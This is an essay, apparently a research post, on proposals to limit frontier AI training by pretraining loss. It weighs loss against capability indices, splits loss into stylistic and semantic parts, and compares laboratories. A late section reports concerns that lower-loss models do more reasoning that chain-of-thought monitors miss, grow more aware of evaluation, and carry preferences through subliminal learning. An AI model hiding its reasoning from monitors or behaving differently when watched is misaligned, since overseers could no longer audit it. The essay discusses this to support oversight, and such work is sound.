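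Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, provides a partial check. It also seems to fall faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's data. According to Techkoll, one reason METR gives is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic published its curve in a reply to Pachocki by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a developer could make a reported loss misstate a model's ability, and a limit on loss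 would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

oaoage gives these examples of the missing gains, using a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
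| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

The comparison shows that loss can rank models wrongly when their post-training differs greatly, as it does here, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4.5 is not. It doesn't show that loss is unrelated to ability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as one would expect from its lower loss.

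Kaplan would instead track several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit them. Kaplan calls the available evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

### How much a limit would slow progress

The missing gains matter less if post-training cannot improve models much without better base models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much post-training has improved models so far, using 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from the model's release date and its base model's loss, adjusted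 for the tokenizer.

The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. Among models with equal base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same ratio held for leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers this far from certain, especially because companies under such a limit would put more effort into post-training than they do now.

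The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports the proposal with reservations. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which developers don't train models with a lower loss than existing models for at least the next few months. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one.

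Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. These methods could leak to other developers. If a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it, the next model could also achieve most of the delayed improvement at once. For example, if research during a one-year limit at 0.76 kept lowering the achievable loss by 0.156 a year, the first model afterwards would have a loss of about 0.60. Developers would skip the whole range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities, and nobody would have studied a model in between. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still favour the limit without this restriction, because a temporary delay does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained.

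### What the average hides

GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics differ in prediction loss by about 0.15 nats per token. The better model could have gained 0.15 nats on every token, making each about 1.16 times as probable, or 3 nats on 5 percent of the tokens, making those about 20 times as probable and leaving the rest unchanged. The average is the same in both cases, but a model with the concentrated gain may have learned something that a model with the uniform gain has not.

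The scored text is computer code, where a token can be hard to predict for several different reasons. This short Python function adds up the price of an order and applies a discount if the order is large:

```python
def order_total(items, discount):
    subtotal = sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)
    if subtotal > 100:
        subtotal = subtotal * (1 - discount)
    return subtotal
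```

**Layout** includes spaces, line breaks and indentation depth. Python requires some indentation here, but the program would run the same with two spaces as with four. The fourth line could also use the shorter equivalent `subtotal *= 1 - discount`.

**Naming** is the choice of a word such as "subtotal" where the programmer could have written "amount". If a model gives "subtotal" a probability of 0.5 when it first appears, the loss is 0.693 nats. All of this loss is stylistic, because changing the name throughout the function would not change what the function does. The four later appearances are easier to predict, since the model can copy the name from earlier in the function.

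**Recalled interfaces** are names that other code has already fixed. If another file defines an item with `price` and `quantity`, a function that uses `cost` and `count` instead would fail. The loss on these names is semantic by that standard, but it reflects knowledge of one company's codebase, or the ability to find the names in the surrounding text, more than knowledge of the world.

**Logic** determines what the program computes. If a model gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `>=` a probability of 0.4, the loss on `>` is 0.511 nats. This loss is semantic because the two versions treat an order of exactly 100 differently. A model that understands discounts can work out `1 - discount`, but it cannot infer that the company chose 100 as the threshold, so part of the loss on logic is entropy that no model can remove.

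With invented numbers, a breakdown could look like this for an earlier model and two possible successors:

| Kind of code | Share of tokens | Earlier model's loss (nats) | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 35% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Naming | 20% | 1.60 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Recalled interfaces | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Logic | 20% | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| All tokens | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

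Successors A and B would be the same point on OpenAI's chart, even though A has learned how the company's programmers name things and B has become better at working out what their programs should do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published one average loss per model, and neither seems to have included a breakdown by kind of token with its curve. The nearest published work is Li and Merrill's comparison of two Olmo models by word class.

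Sorting the tokens of a program has the same weakness as sorting words. The name `order_total` counts as naming, but it also indicates what the function is for and makes much of the logic easier to predict. The loss on the name therefore includes some of the semantic component.

Code has two advantages over prose for separating style from meaning. Two programs can count as having the same meaning if they give the same output for every input, a rule that does not depend on the model being tested. Ordinary programming tools can also rename variables and change a file's layout without altering what the code does, whereas a chatbot that rewrites an abstract often changes its facts. An analyst could score two models on the original files and on versions with the variables automatically renamed. If the newer model's lead shrank from 150 nats per file to 50, most of its lead on the original files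 would depend on predicting the original names.

The rule is still imperfect. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, and tests cover only some inputs. Two programs can also give the same results at very different speeds. Comments never affect the output, so the rule treats them as style even when they explain why the code works.

### Tracking capability

Splitting the loss into components would not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. If GPT-4o and o1 had the same base model, their base loss and each of its components would be identical on every token. Scoring the post-trained models instead would mix the effect of any gain in knowledge with that of the poorer calibration that post-training often causes.

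Loss and capability measures have also changed pace at different times. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and written reasoning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in that period. Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up, possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

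In 2026 the opposite happened. The loss began to fall quickly, but the trend did not change in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used to evaluate public models. In a note of 5 December, three of the same METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts and can recognise a correct solution will succeed within five attempts 97 percent of the time, and improving that skill need not change its base loss. Both indices allow models to use many tokens, so they would reflect the skill, while the loss would not. According to Techkoll, METR presents this as one possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

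A breakdown of OpenAI's loss could test another explanation, that most of the fall in 2026 was on names, layout and recalled interfaces. In that case, one would not expect a matching jump in general ability. Ord has raised a related concern, that recent models have trained with more focus on code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because measuring loss on web pages or mixed text instead of code made little difference. But a model could have improved at predicting wording, as distinct from content, in all of these texts.

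The total loss is useful for tracking pretraining within one company. Raschka points out that it measures prediction, not success at tasks, yet finds that it still matches the perceived performance of models surprisingly well. Splitting the loss into stylistic and semantic components would help explain a sudden change in the curve, but an overseer who wants to know what a finished system can do has to test it.

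### Knowledge a model does not state

An overseer may also want to find facts that a model has learned but does not output, either because post-training has taught it to refuse or because it seldom produces the answer. Later refusal training does not affect a base model's loss on a text that states such a fact, so that loss is a reasonable place to look. However, a model can have learned some facts and still give them very low probability.

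The average loss over a large test set is useless for detecting whether a model has learned a single dangerous fact. If the loss on one sentence stating the fact drops from 7 nats to 1, the average over a million tokens falls by 0.000006 nats. The overseer would need passages written to test particular facts, in several wordings, with false versions for comparison. A semantic component computed on those passages could reveal that the model had learned the fact, but only if the overseer had thought to include it. The overseer would have no such passages for capabilities that nobody has anticipated, which are Pachocki's main concern.

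The undivided loss does seem to be related to a model's unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower base loss can do more work after finetuning without writing out their reasoning. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would then miss more of it. Pachocki also expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be harder to audit and more aware of being evaluated.

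This gives overseers a reason to watch the total loss, which can indicate that a model may be able to hide more but cannot reveal what it is hiding. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' base loss relates to the length of tasks they can do without written reasoning. Splitting the loss might show whether this relationship depends mainly on predicting content. It would be unwise to discard the stylistic component, since subliminal learning shows that wording can pass on a preference that no reader would notice.

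### Comparing laboratories

Pachocki's limits would have to apply to several companies, whose models use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 760 nats on a file, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58 nats. Under a limit of 0.70, one company could continue and the other would have to stop, although their models predicted the file equally well.

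OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. Dividing the total by the number of bytes would remove most of the problem. Davidmanheim accepts that an adjustment is possible, but thinks someone making a good-faith effort at a common rule would not leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting.

Differences between the companies' data are a bigger obstacle. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared, not the values, because each company uses its own code. But slopes can differ even when the models improve by the same amount. If both models in the example improved by 150 nats, their averages would fall by 0.15 and 0.12. Percentages would remove that difference, but a company whose code had higher entropy would show a smaller percentage for the same reduction in error.

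Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could quite easily build a shared data set. Splitting the loss into style and meaning would be most useful for this kind of comparison, because a model trained on one company's code may predict that company's names and layout better than a rival's model does, which would make it look more capable than it is. Comparing the loss on logic, or the losses before and after renaming, would depend less on whose conventions the test set followed. Both companies would still have to use the same rule for what counts as meaning.

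### Requirements for using a split

An oversight body that wanted to split prediction loss into stylistic and semantic components would first need a fixed test set that no developer had trained on, and someone independent to run the test. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post does not name an adjudicator. They also want technical auditors who can examine a company's training data and methods.

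The set would have to be large, because estimating the average loss for a group with 5 percent of the tokens takes about 20 times as much text as estimating the overall average equally precisely, if the group's losses vary as much. OpenAI's small sample might be enough to estimate the total loss but not its components. Old and new models would also have to score the same files, so that the entropy of the text cancels when their losses are compared.

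The analyst should define each group by stretches of characters instead of tokens, because one tokenizer may join a line break to the following word while another separates them. When a token crosses a boundary between groups, everyone has to use the same rule to divide its loss. The oversight body should publish these rules, along with its rule for which programs count as equivalent, before it sees any model's results. Otherwise a developer or a critic could choose the division that favours their case.

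Even a precise split is worth the effort only if it predicts something that the total loss does not. Researchers could easily test this on Ivanov's 19 open-weight models, whose base losses and capability scores are already known. They could replace the total loss in Ivanov's formula with separate losses on logic and naming, then check whether it predicts the scores of later models better. The original formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores using total loss and release date, so there is limited room for improvement within this group. A split might matter more for models that break the trend, but the 19 may include too few of those to tell.
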